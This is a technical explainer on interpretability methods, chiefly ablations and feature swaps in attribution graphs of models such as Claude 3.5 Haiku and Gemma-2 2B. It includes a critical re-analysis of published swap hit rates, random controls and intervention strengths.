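An effect that shows up in the logits may not show up in accuracy. Removing the wrong-name heads from OLMoE left its accuracy almost unchanged, but the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from 3.95 logits to 0.95. Removing OLMo's starting-year heads lowered the logit difference by 1.98, while accuracy fell by less than a point. In both cases, the right answer usually stayed ahead, but by a smaller margin.

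In Pythia, removing the right-name heads raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the wrong-name heads lowered it by 33. If these effects simply added, removing both groups would lower accuracy by 26 points. It fell by 53, and the wrong name now scored higher on average. The extra loss of about 27 points is the interaction between the two groups, and it suggests that the right-name heads do contribute when the wrong-name heads are missing. Xu interprets this as a redundant route to the answer. Some of the extra loss could still be general damage from removing more heads, or an effect of measuring it in accuracy. Removing a larger random group of heads would help to check for general damage.

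An ablation can also greatly improve accuracy. On the task about people and cities, Pythia's accuracy rose from 49% to 86% after Xu removed five heads that seemed to fetch the right city. Four of them mainly attended to the first token, and Xu suggests that this interfered with the task. Removing any one of the five alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. These gains add up to at least 65 points, but removing all five together raised accuracy by only 37, so the heads' effects overlap. The gap is partly because accuracy could rise by at most 51 points.

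The important heads also differed between models. Removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered Pythia's accuracy on the name task by 82 points. Removing the same kind of head from OLMoE raised its accuracy on that task by 26 points, but lowered it by 58 points on sequences and 38 on cities. Among the 12 combinations of task and model, no two had both the same most important kind of head and a similar effect from removing it. Xu tested only one trained copy of each model, so we can't tell how much of this variation comes from the architecture or data and how much from chance in training. Either way, a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to whether a model relies on it for a task.

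### The right part in the wrong story

Even a large and specific effect may leave the details of a mechanism uncertain. For example, in the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36+59, one route computes the last digit from 6 and 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. The routes combine to give 95.

If the model added the remaining digit to itself, suppressing the "ends in 6" features would give 98 and suppressing the "ends in 9" features would give 92. The actual answers were 98 and 91. If the last digit had been random after each intervention, the chance of at least one match would have been 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The 98 is therefore weak evidence for this explanation, and the 91 is evidence against it.

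The results fit the broader diagram better. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either group of last-digit features, the later features for the last digit weakened, but those for the size of the sum stayed mostly the same. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the later size features and left the last-digit features mostly the same. Suppressing the features that combine 6 and 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers, as we might expect if the model still had an estimate of the sum but had lost its exact last digit. These results support two partly separate routes, but they don't show what a route computes when one of its inputs is pushed below zero.

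### What each outcome allows

The readings below assume that the researcher chose the parts and the measure beforehand. More than one reading can be true at once.

| Outcome | Possible readings | A useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one part has no effect | It is irrelevant, another part is enough, later parts compensate, or the measure is too coarse | Remove it together with likely backups, hold later parts at their original values, and check the logits |
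| Separate effects are small but the joint effect is large | The parts cover for each other, or removing more parts causes general damage | Remove random groups of the same total size |
| Each separate effect is about as large as the joint effect | The answer needs both parts, or each removal pushes the measure to its limit | Use weaker interventions and measure the logit difference |
| The joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects | The parts contribute separately, or opposite interactions cancel out in the average | Calculate the interaction for each prompt |
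| The effect is large, but random parts do similar damage | The model needs something in those layers for many tasks | Measure the damage on unrelated tasks |
| The effect is large and random parts do little | The part matters for this task, though its proposed role may be wrong | Test a specific prediction about the new answer |
| The answer improves | The part opposes the right answer or interferes with the task, or compensation overshoots | Remove parts one at a time and freeze the later ones |
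| The answer changes, but not to the predicted one | The proposed role is wrong in detail, or the intervention created an unnatural state | Replace the part with its value from another prompt |

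## Swapping features between prompts, step by step

A feature swap, unlike an ablation, tests whether the model gives one particular new answer. The model runs on a base prompt, and a donor prompt supplies the new features.

### The procedure

1. Choose a donor prompt that differs from the base prompt in one part. The full base prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Lindsey and colleagues replaced Dallas with Oakland.
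2. Build an attribution graph for each prompt and group the features into supernodes.
3. Match the groups by role. "California" matches "Texas" because the city's features excite it and it excites features for saying a particular capital.
4. Decide which token positions to change. If the "Texas" features are active at "Dallas", the "California" features should go there too.
5. Choose the layers and the strengths, preferably before seeing any answers.
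6. Run the model on the base prompt and suppress the base group.
7. In the same run, add the donor group, using its activations from the donor prompt.
8. Record the probabilities of the old answer, the predicted answer and any others, and check how the other groups in the diagram responded.

It helps if the donor city is not a capital. If the donor prompt had been about the state containing Sacramento, features for the word "Sacramento" could have been included in the "California" group, and the swap might have worked by inserting the answer directly.

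Matching groups by role can cause the same problem. One feature in the Dallas graph is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, so a researcher could easily have put it in the "Texas" group. Lindsey and colleagues put it in "say Austin" because its main effect on this prompt is to promote the word "Austin". A similar feature for Sacramento must stay out of the donor group, because adding it would push the model directly towards the predicted answer. Sorting features this way takes judgment, but *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to automate much of it and tests the resulting groups with swaps between entities.

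Researchers also have to choose carefully which token positions to change. In Hanna and colleagues' Gemma-2 2B graph, the "Texas" group contains six features, all at the token "Dallas". One of the six is also active at the final "is", but the researchers' swap changed "Texas" only at "Dallas". The feature at "is" could still push the model towards Austin, unless the change at "Dallas" also lowered it. If the two cities' names have different numbers of tokens, the researcher also has to decide which positions correspond, for example by matching the last token of each name.

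### The formula

At each chosen layer and position, the swap changes the activation as follows:

new activation = original activation + sum over the base group of (*s* − 1) × *a* × *d* + sum over the donor group of (*t* × *a*′ − *a*) × *d*

Here *a* is a feature's activation on the base prompt, *a*′ is its activation on the donor prompt, and *d* is its decoder vector for that layer. The base group has strength *s* and the donor group has strength *t*. With transcoders, the activation on the left is the output of an MLP layer.

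Both strengths set a value that replaces the feature's original one. A base strength of 0 is a zero ablation. Most donor features are inactive on the base prompt, so their *a* is 0 and the last term is just *t* × *a*′ × *d*. A feature that is active on both prompts, such as one for US states in general, should usually belong in neither group, because the swap would otherwise suppress and add the same feature.

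The earlier example with invented numbers had an activation vector of (5.4, 3.7), the sum of "Texas" (2.4, 3.2), "capital" (2, 0) and an error term (1, 0.5). Suppose "California" contributes (2.4, −1.8) on the Oakland prompt. Zeroing "Texas" and adding "California" at its donor activation gives (5.4, −1.3). Setting "Texas" to −2 times its original activation and "California" to 2 times its donor activation gives (3.0, −9.5). This stronger swap changes the vector by more than two and a half times as much, and moves it much further from anything the model produced on either prompt.

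### How this differs from patching the whole activation

In the older method of activation patching, the researcher would copy the entire vector from the Oakland prompt. The copied vector differs from the original in three ways:

donor activation − base activation = difference in the chosen groups + difference in all other features + difference in the error terms

A feature swap with strengths of 0 and +1 changes only the chosen groups. In the example, suppose the Oakland vector also contains "capital" (2, 0) and an error term of (0.2, 1.5), for a total of (4.6, −0.3). Subtracting the feature swap's result, (5.4, −1.3), from this total gives (−0.8, 1.0), which is the difference between the error terms.

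In a real model, the gap would also include many features that the diagram leaves out, such as ones for Oakland, its sports teams or the San Francisco Bay. If copying the whole vector produces Sacramento, something at that layer and position determines the answer, but it might be the city and not the state. A model that looked up capitals directly from cities would pass this test. A feature swap is a better test of whether the state matters, provided the features represent the state.

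A whole-activation patch also has advantages. It uses a vector the model produced, needs no strength setting, and includes anything the dictionary missed. Running both tests can therefore help explain a failed feature swap. If the patch works and the feature swap doesn't, the relevant information may be in the error term or in features outside the group, or the swap may have been too weak. If both fail, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or position.

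### Suppressing each group in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Before swapping anything, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the groups in the Dallas graph one at a time, setting each to −2 times its original activation. The last column gives the other groups' activations as a percentage of their original values.

| Group suppressed | Likeliest answers | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin 98% | 100% |
| "Dallas" | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% | "Texas" and "say Austin" 0%, the rest 88–100% |
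| "capital" | Texas 66%, "the" 6% | "say a capital" and "say Austin" 5% or less, the rest 67–93% |
| "say a capital" | Texas 76%, "located" 4% | "say Austin" 18%, the rest 91–100% |
| "Texas" | Nothing above 11%, Austin 6% | "say Austin" 21%, the rest about 100% |
| "state" | Austin 91% | 41–96% |

Suppressing the "Dallas", "capital" or "say a capital" features removed one part of the answer and mostly preserved the other, as expected from the diagram. Suppressing "state" had much less effect, perhaps because "Dallas" alone is enough to activate "Texas" in a model trained on a lot of text about both.

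Only some of the figures in the last column are evidence for the diagram. The words "capital" and "state" come before "Dallas" in the prompt, and attention only carries information forwards, so nothing done at "Dallas" could have changed the features at those words. The "say a capital" group could have changed, so the fact that it stayed at 88% or more supports the diagram. The results matched the diagram less closely when the researchers suppressed "capital". The diagram has no arrow from "capital" to three of the groups, so they should have been unaffected, but one fell to 67%.

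The results for "Dallas" and "Texas" are also surprisingly different. Suppressing "Dallas" produced other capitals, while suppressing "Texas" left the model with no clear answer, with "located" and "not" among its likelier continuations. When the researchers suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features only fell to zero, but when they suppressed "Texas" directly, they pushed those features far below zero, which could have disrupted the model in a way that losing "Texas" did not. A zero ablation of "Texas" would help to test this explanation.

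### Replacing Texas with other places

The researchers then kept "Texas" at −2 and added the corresponding group from each of five donor prompts. The strengths in the table multiply the activations the added features had on their donor prompts.

| Donor prompt asks about | Group added | Strength | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state containing Oakland | "California" | +2 | Sacramento, 97% |
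| The state containing Savannah | "Georgia" | +2 | Atlanta, 78% |
| The province containing Vancouver | "British Columbia" | +8 | Victoria, 92% |
| The country containing Shanghai | "China" | +8 | Beijing, 66% |
| The empire containing Thessaloniki | "Byzantine Empire" | +8 | Constantinople, 93% |

All five swaps gave the predicted capital. This is much stronger evidence than a fall in the probability of Austin, because general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce five different correct answers. The donor cities weren't capitals, and the base prompt still mentioned only Dallas. The less likely answers also fit the circuit claim. After the Georgia swap, they included Sacramento, Albany and Columbia, all state capitals.

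The other groups mostly behaved as the diagram predicts. "Say Austin" fell to 0% of its original activation in four of the swaps and to 18% in the Byzantine one. "Say a capital" varied more, from 59% in the China swap to 108% in the British Columbia swap. The diagram has no arrow from the place to "say a capital", so this variation may mean that the request for a capital is not entirely separate from the place.

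Lindsey and colleagues note that the swaps needing greater strength were the ones that added something other than a US state. They suggest these features may "fit" less naturally into the mechanism active on the Dallas prompt. This is plausible, since the base prompt still asks about a state, and China is not one.

The donor prompts suggest another explanation. The Oakland and Savannah prompts changed only the city, but the other three changed two parts of the base prompt, also replacing "state" with "province", "country" or "empire". The feature groups might also differ in size. Strength is only a multiplier, and a group with few or weak features needs a larger multiplier to have the same effect, as Ameisen and colleagues found when they suppressed groups in their acronym graph. We would need to know the length of the vector added in each swap to tell whether China really needed a larger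 change than California.

Even +2 is higher than the activation on the donor prompt. Ameisen and colleagues say that they often have to add features at well above their typical activations. They suspect the reasons are the same as for pushing suppressed features below zero. Such results are more informative when researchers report the whole range of strengths and the point at which the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on opposites and synonyms, where they used six times the donor activation but reported that the answer changed at about four times.

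They also swapped features in an arithmetic task. The prompt listed academic citations, and the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. One of the active features responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This matches the feature's label, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The swap is better evidence about what the feature does than the earlier experiment on 36+59, in which the researchers only pushed features below zero.

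### Changing a planned rhyme

The rhyming experiment shows that a swap can also test where the model keeps information. Claude 3.5 Haiku received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained "rabbit" and "habit" features at the newline token, before the second line had begun, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose its rhyme when it reached the end of that line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated both groups, which then promoted the final word.

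To test this, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature they had found in a different poem. They repeated the intervention at different tokens and measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline.

This result makes it less likely that a "green" feature just pushes the model towards saying "green" wherever someone adds it. If it did, adding it near the end of the line, where the model was about to choose the word, should have worked at least as well. The other positions also serve as a control for general damage. The researchers made the same kind of change there without affecting the final word, so the size of the intervention alone can't explain the result at the newline.

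The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so an intervention at another token leaves the original plan in place to compete with "green". A better comparison would suppress the original plan at the newline every time and vary only the position of "green". It would also let the attention patterns change in response. If the researchers froze these patterns, as in their other experiments, later tokens could read a plan only from positions they already attended to.

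The planned word also affected the words before it. The same "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When the researchers had the model regenerate the whole second line, 500 times for each intervention, it restructured the line to reach the new word.

They then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. For a poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" led to a second line about a meadow, and adding "rabbit" led to one about a lone white rabbit. In one published example, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare". The feature may therefore represent the animal as well as the word, in which case the model doesn't always plan an exact ending.

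### Running a swap with circuit-tracer

Researchers outside Anthropic can run these experiments on open models with circuit-tracer, a software library. According to Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing*, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as Anthropic Fellows, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. The library's case studies replicate the original Haiku work on a different model, but the group behind them was not independent, because Ameisen and Lindsey led the original work.

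The user loads a model and its transcoders and enters a prompt. The library builds a graph by working backwards from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability. The user then prunes the graph, inspects its features in a browser and groups them by hand.

The user enters an intervention as four numbers, which give the layer, position, feature and new activation. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. The last number is not a multiplier, so to apply a strength of −2 to a feature with an activation of 4, the user enters −8. The library returns the new logits and the new activations of all the features, so the user can see how the rest of the circuit responded.

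Hanna and colleagues used it to repeat the Dallas swap on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found "Texas" and "California" groups in the graphs for the Dallas and Oakland prompts. They then set "Texas" to −4 times its original activation and "California" to 10 times its original activation, using constrained patching. (The chart of their results gives the prompt as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which differs slightly from the wording in their text.)

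| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | Austin 44.1% | Sacramento 30.3% |
| Second | "not" 7.7% | "San" 11.2% |
| Third | "the" 5.3% | Austin 8.7% |
| Fourth | Texas 4.1% | "not" 7.7% |
| Fifth | "Fort" 3.6% | "the" 4.1% |

The swap succeeded in making Sacramento the most likely answer, but its probability reached only 30%, compared with 97% on Haiku, even though the strengths used on Gemma were much greater. Gemma also gave Austin a lower probability to begin with. The probability of "San" rose too. This token could begin San Francisco or San Diego, which would mean the model had switched to California but was partly failing to choose its capital. It could also begin San Antonio, which is in Texas. Letting the model write one more token would show which city it was naming.

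People can run similar experiments on Neuronpedia without writing any code. In one demonstration on the Dallas prompt, Neuronpedia reports that suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer Texas, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer Albany. Steering with a California feature from outside the Dallas graph made it answer Sacramento. Neuronpedia calls the suppression results "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit but not proof. The California result suggests that a researcher doesn't always need a full donor graph, although without one it is harder to know whether the new feature plays the same role as the old one.

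In the library's other case study, also on Gemma-2 2B, Hanna and colleagues suppressed a group of features without replacing it. The model normally continued the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") with "baloncesto en la NBA". They found separate groups for basketball and for Spanish, then set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values at every position except the start-of-text marker, and kept doing so as the model wrote. The model now continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

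The model switched to English but kept writing about basketball, which supports the separation between the two groups. However, it got the team wrong, since Jordan never played for Boston. One sampled continuation is not enough to tell whether the intervention damaged the model's knowledge of Jordan or whether the model would sometimes have made this mistake anyway. The experiment also didn't test a replacement, which would have required adding features for another language, such as French, and checking that the model switched to it.

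### Swaps on newer models

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2 2B both date from 2024. Hanna and colleagues first released the library with support for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Transcoders are now also available for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and for Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Researchers can therefore try swaps on larger models, but they still have to find and match the groups.

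In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) swapped features between two prompts in Gemma-3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. Both prompts contained the words "This is the planet", one with a picture of Mars and the other with a picture of Earth. They built a graph for each prompt and found groups of features in the middle layers that responded to how each planet looks. In the run with the Mars picture, they suppressed the "Mars" group and activated the "Earth" group. The later features and the model's answer then became related to Earth.

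The donor is a good match because the text is identical and only the picture differs. But the answer is the name of the planet in the picture, so the swap doesn't test whether the model combined the planet with anything else. The evidence is also weaker than in the Dallas studies because Yang and colleagues ran all their experiments in a version of the model whose MLP layers they had replaced with transcoders, and they judged the results by inspection. The swap shows that the "Earth" features control the answer in this substitute. To show the same for Gemma itself, the researchers would have to make the same change in the original model.

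## How often swaps succeed, and against which controls

The place swaps on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2 2B all produced the right capital, but we can't estimate how often swaps succeed from a handful of published successes. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, measured the rate with 44,596 interventions on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 2B. (The conference abstract gives 45,596.) The first version of the study, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* (November 2025), grouped features without changing anything inside the model. The June 2026 revision added the swaps to test whether the groups' labels were accurate.

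### Labels from probe prompts

The prompts come from four domains, and each one depends on a fact that the prompt doesn't mention.

| Domain | Example prompt | Parts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | The capital of the state containing Dallas is | city, state, capital | 2,450 |
| Books | The author of the book featuring Holden Caulfield is | character, book, author | 90 |
| Products | The company that makes the iPhone was founded by | product, company, founder | 132 |
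| Paintings | The first name of the painter of Nighthawks is | painting, painter, first name | 90 |

A pair is one base prompt and one donor prompt, and the order matters, so 50 states give 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs. The last part in each domain is the answer, so "capital" means a city such as Austin or Sacramento, not the request for a capital.

For each prompt, Birardi and Paulo built an attribution graph with a cross-layer transcoder and kept the features that carried 95% of the influence. A second language model listed likely concepts and wrote a few probe prompts about them, such as "A famous product is the iPhone". Fixed rules then labelled each feature by where it was most active. One feature was labelled "iPhone" because it peaked on that word whenever the word appeared. A feature that peaked on "is" just before a name became a "say" feature for that name. Features with the same role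 and name formed a supernode. The process took 14 to 24 minutes per prompt, compared with about two hours by hand. The researchers froze the thresholds in their rules before the main experiment.

The default swap suppressed the base groups at a strength of −2, added the donor groups at 20, and left attention free to respond. The model then wrote about ten tokens. A run counted as a hit if the output contained the full answer, if its first token was part of the answer, or if it contained any word of three or more letters from the answer. A few generic words, such as "city" for the US prompts, did not count.

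They settled on these rules after reading outputs that had counted as misses under a stricter rule. Most of those outputs gave the right answer, but a token late or with different punctuation. The rules are rather generous, though. "Oklahoma" counts as naming Oklahoma City, so a hit for that donor doesn't show that the model went from the state to its capital.

### Random features, influential features and shuffled labels

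Each control rules out a different explanation for a hit.

The *matched random control* uses the same number of features as the real swap, spread across layers in the same way, but drawn from outside every labelled group in the domain. It tests whether any similar disturbance would produce the answer. Birardi and Paulo drew three random sets for each pair.

Random features may matter less to the prompt than labelled ones. The *influence-matched control* therefore takes the most influential features in the attribution graph, whatever their labels, until their total influence reaches that of the labelled features. If five labelled features have an influence of 0.01 each and the two strongest features have 0.03 and 0.02, the control uses those two. It does this separately for the base and the donor.

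The *shuffled-label control* keeps a set of features but reassigns the labels among them, so that features for the word "capital" might be swapped in as if they represented Texas. If the swap still worked, its success would not depend on the labels being correct. The researchers used this control only for swaps with Dallas as the donor.

None of these controls matches features by activation, which determines how large an edit a given strength makes. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) does match activations in its ablations, where removing the most active features had about 1.5 times the effect of removing other active features with similar activations.

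### How much of 72.8% comes from choosing the best run

The labelled groups reached a headline hit rate of 72.8% on US capitals (against 0.7% for random features), 77.8% on books (against 0%), 41.7% on products (against 7.6%) and 18.9% on paintings (against 1.1%). But in these headline figures, a pair counts as a success if any of several attempts worked.

With three parts, there are seven possible swaps: each part alone, each combination of two, and all three together. Birardi and Paulo ran all seven on every pair and kept the best result. When a swap failed at the default strength, they also searched for a better one. The table separates these steps.

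| Hit rate | US capitals | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts, default strength | 31.4% | 6.7% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| Best single choice of parts for the domain, default strength | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 6.7% |
| Best of seven for each pair, default strength | 69.8% | 76.7% | 41.7% | 13.3% |
| Best of seven for each pair, tuned strength | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |
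| Best of three random sets, tuned strength | 0.7% | 0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |

For US capitals, choosing the best parts separately for each pair added 26 points over the best single choice, and then tuning the strength added only 3 more. A researcher who chose the parts in advance and swapped the same ones for every state could have expected a success rate of about 44%. Choosing one of the seven swaps at random would have given about 23%.

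The random side had three attempts rather than seven, also with tuned strengths, so it was only partly compensated for the selection. The most direct comparison is between one labelled swap of all three parts and one random set, both at the default strength, because the random sets were matched to that swap. For US capitals, the labelled swap succeeded 31.4% of the time and the random set 4.6%.

More attempts would not have closed the gap if the attempts are independent. A random set that hits 4.6% of the time, the highest random rate in the study, has a 1 − 0.954⁷ chance of at least one hit in seven attempts, or about 28%, which is well short of 69.8%. The labelled groups clearly redirect the model more often than random features do, though less reliably than the headline suggests. Paintings are the exception, with a hit rate of at most 6.7% for any fixed choice of parts.

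The products domain shows why controls need tuning too. Tuning raised the random hit rate there from 1.5% to 7.6% but did not improve the best-of-seven result for labelled groups. Tuning only the labelled groups would have made the random rate look five times lower.

The number of pairs also makes the evidence look more precise than it is. The 90 book pairs come from ten characters, and each character's features appear in 18 of them, so one bad group of features can cause many failures. Birardi and Paulo's significance tests treat the pairs as independent, so p-values below 10⁻³⁰ overstate the certainty. Resampling whole states or characters would be better.

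### Which parts redirect the answer

The seven swaps differed greatly. These are the US results at the default strength:

| Parts swapped | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State | 24.1% |
| City and state | 15.8% |
| City and capital | 15.9% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| All three | 31.5% |

When only the state is swapped, the model has to supply the new capital without the donor city's features or features for the answer. No other swap requires this, so the state-only swap's 24.1% is the figure most relevant to composition.

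Adding the city features weakened every swap that worked reasonably well without them. Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that these features represent what the model reads, so they interfere with the features for what it should say. A simpler explanation is that adding more features at a strength of 20 makes the edit too large. When the researchers tuned the strength for the swap of all three parts, its hit rate rose to 43.1%, almost the same as for the swap of state and capital at the default strength. So for US capitals, the city features may do harm mainly by making the edit too large.

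Size explains much less of the result for books. Swapping the book and author succeeded 66.7% of the time, but adding the character lowered this to 5.6%. Tuning the strength of the three-part swap raised it only to 15.6%, so the character features seem to interfere.

Some failures suggest that a label was too broad. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka. The "Kansas" group may represent places in Kansas more than the state itself. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the prompt asked for the founder, but adding the "company" group produced "Rift", the Oculus headset. Both interventions moved the model to the donor's subject without producing the right answer, and a count of successes doesn't distinguish such failures from nonsense.

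### Removing the old answer is easy

A swap can remove the old answer and produce the new one, and researchers sometimes report these effects together. In this study, one did not always accompany the other.

| Default strength, all three parts | US capitals | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer gone, labelled | 92.8% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 37.8% |
| Old answer gone, random | 83.4% | 88.1% | 87.4% | 74.4% |
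| New answer given, labelled | 31.4% | 6.7% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| New answer given, random | 4.6% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Random features removed the old answer in 74% to 88% of runs, and they did so more often than the labelled groups in three of the four domains (books, products and paintings). By that measure alone, random features would have been the better circuit in those three domains.

Birardi and Paulo say that suppression only requires covering the base prompt's circuit, whereas redirection requires features that specify the new answer. The claim about redirection fits the results. The claim about suppression is less convincing, because the random features come from outside every labelled group and so don't cover the labelled circuit. General damage is a likelier cause. The random runs also *added* random features at a strength of 20, which could remove the old answer on its own.

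Even with labelled groups, swaps removed the old answer without producing the new one in about 63% of US capital pairs. A fall in the old answer's probability is therefore weak evidence for a group's label unless a random control produces a much smaller fall.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group features directly from their descriptions. On 100 two-hop questions about capitals, also put to Gemma-2 2B, it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. Setting that group to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised the probability, even on questions that Gemma had originally answered wrongly. The increase is better evidence that the group helps to produce the answer, because it is harder to explain as damage to the model, but it doesn't test whether a different state would produce a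 different capital.

### A random rate that falls when it should rise

Birardi and Paulo's figures for random features on US capitals contradict each other. Single random sets at the default strength have a hit rate of 4.6%. The reported rate falls to 0.7% when they take the best of three sets and also tune the strength, although taking the best of several attempts can't lower a success rate.

A rate of 4.6% over 7,350 random runs is about 338 hits. Each pair had three runs, so at least 113 pairs, or 4.6% of all pairs, must have had a hit. The best-of-three rate before any tuning should be between 4.6% and 13.8%. But another table gives it as 0.2%, or five pairs, which could account for at most 15 of the 338 hits. Tuning then adds twelve more pairs, raising the rate to 0.7%.

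The other measures change as expected. The median rank of the intended answer among the model's possible next tokens improves from 566 to 148 when the researchers take the best run. The figures for the other three domains are also consistent. This suggests that the runs are the same and the researchers counted hits differently for the two US figures.

The excluded word "city" could explain the extra hits. Four state capitals contain it (Oklahoma City, Salt Lake City, Carson City and Jefferson City), and they were the intended answer in 588 of the random runs. If the 4.6% figure came from a version of the rules that didn't exclude "city", the word would have to appear in about 55% of those 588 runs to produce the extra hits. That is plausible for a damaged model continuing a sentence about capitals, but only rescoring the saved outputs would show whether it happened.

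If this is right, the true random rate is close to zero, and the labelled groups' advantage is larger than the figures of 31.4% and 4.6% suggest. If the higher figure is right, the 0.7% in the headline comparison is too low by a factor of at least six. The labelled groups do better in both cases.

The influence-matched result for products has a smaller problem. The study reports hit rates of 50.0% for labelled groups and 1.1% for the control on 132 pairs, but no whole number of hits out of 132 rounds to 1.1%. The rates fit 90 pairs, with 45 hits for the labelled groups and 1 for the control. Using 90 pairs would also explain why the labelled rate is 50.0% here and 41.7% elsewhere.

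### Automatic and human groups for Dallas

A person had already grouped 22 of the Dallas prompt's features in a public graph, so results on this prompt can be compared with human judgment. Birardi and Paulo used each of the other 49 states as the base and tried to make the model answer Austin with different sets of features from the Dallas graph.

| Features added | States redirected to Austin | Hit rate per set of features tried | Average number added |
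|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 30.1% | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 26.2% | 4.0 |
| 21 most influential | 3 of 49 | 6.1% | 21 |
| 100 most influential | 6 of 49 | 12.2% | 100 |
| 200 most influential | 1 of 49 | 2.0% | 200 |
| Human features, shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 0% | 3.4 |

The human groups did almost as well as the automatic ones with about four features at a time and a lower median strength (2.0 against 4.1). But the automatic grouping supplied the *suppressed* features in every row, so this compares only the added features.

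The labelled groups again had seven attempts per state, while the sets of most influential features had one, with tuned strength. Measuring the hit rate per set removes this advantage and shrinks the gap between the automatic groups and the 100 most influential features from 82% against 12% to 30% against 12%. The influence-matched control across the four domains also had only one set per pair, which may partly explain its low rates of 4.2% on US capitals and 4.4% on books. For paintings, the difference was 16.1% against 7.1% on 56 pairs, which could easily be chance.

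An earlier run shows the combined effect of the extra attempts and the labels. Birardi and Paulo divided the most influential features into parts using the automatic labels and tried all seven combinations. The top 200 features then redirected 82% of states, the same share as the automatic groups. The researchers rejected this version because the control used the labels it was supposed to do without. That objection is fair, but the replacement removed the seven attempts as well as the labels. Randomly dividing the same 200 features into three parts and trying all seven combinations would show whether the labels or the extra attempts made the difference.

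The shuffled labels come closest to such a test. The shuffled groups were tested with the same seven combinations and the same search for strengths as the human groups, and never produced Austin. Extra attempts alone therefore don't make a set of relevant features work. But the features in the shuffled groups had an average total influence of only 0.004, compared with 0.014 for the human groups. Shuffling only among features of similar influence would avoid this difference.

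### What a strength of −2 means here

On Haiku, a strength of −2 meant setting a feature to −2 times its original activation. Birardi and Paulo's method instead *adds* −2 times the feature's contribution and leaves the original in place. For a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4, the options are:

| Intervention | Final value | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −4 |
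| −2 times the contribution, added | −4 | −8 |
| −2 times the contribution, replacing the original | −8 | −12 |

In the terms used for the Haiku experiments, the added version has a strength of −1. The study elsewhere describes its multiplier as driving features "to near zero", but that isn't true under either reading, so its suppression results come from negative steering, not zero ablation.

The positive strength is less ambiguous because adding and replacing are equivalent for a donor feature that is inactive on the base prompt. The double counting described for cross-layer features would still make the effect larger if the researchers added each layer's vector while the model ran.

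A strength of 20 was too high for many pairs. In a swap from Ohio to Oklahoma at that strength, the model's first token was "AddTagHelper", a fragment of program code, but the same swap succeeded at a strength of 5. Of 42 swaps into Oklahoma that had failed at 20, 37 succeeded at 5. Strengths of 50, 100 and 200, tried on 80 near misses, produced no new hits.

The tuned strengths that succeeded clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. Neither value is on the grid of seven strengths that the researchers say they tried first, yet they attribute 93% of the tuned successes to that grid. Anyone repeating the study would therefore do better to take the exact search from the released logs.

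A high KL divergence from the original output was some indication that an edit was excessive. The 30 US runs that Birardi and Paulo examined produced seven hits, all at a KL divergence below 12. For ten pairs, they also fitted a straight line to the KL divergence at donor strengths of 5, 10 and 20. Extending these lines to a strength of zero, where only the suppression remains, gives values between 5 and 14. This rough extrapolation suggests that the suppression alone changed the output drastically.

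### Ceilings and untested pairs

A hit rate of 44% is hard to judge without knowing the highest rate a swap at those layers and positions could reach. Copying the whole activation vector from the donor prompt gives an estimate of that maximum.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, report such a ceiling for swaps in Gemma-3 4B. For each word, they use the direction at a given layer that most raises the model's score for that word, averaged over many prompts, rather than a dictionary feature. To swap France for Japan, they remove the part of the vector that lies along the "France" direction and add twice as much along the "Japan" direction. On prompts asking for a country's capital, this produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs at the best layer. Copying the whole vector did so for 99%, and random edits of the same size never did.

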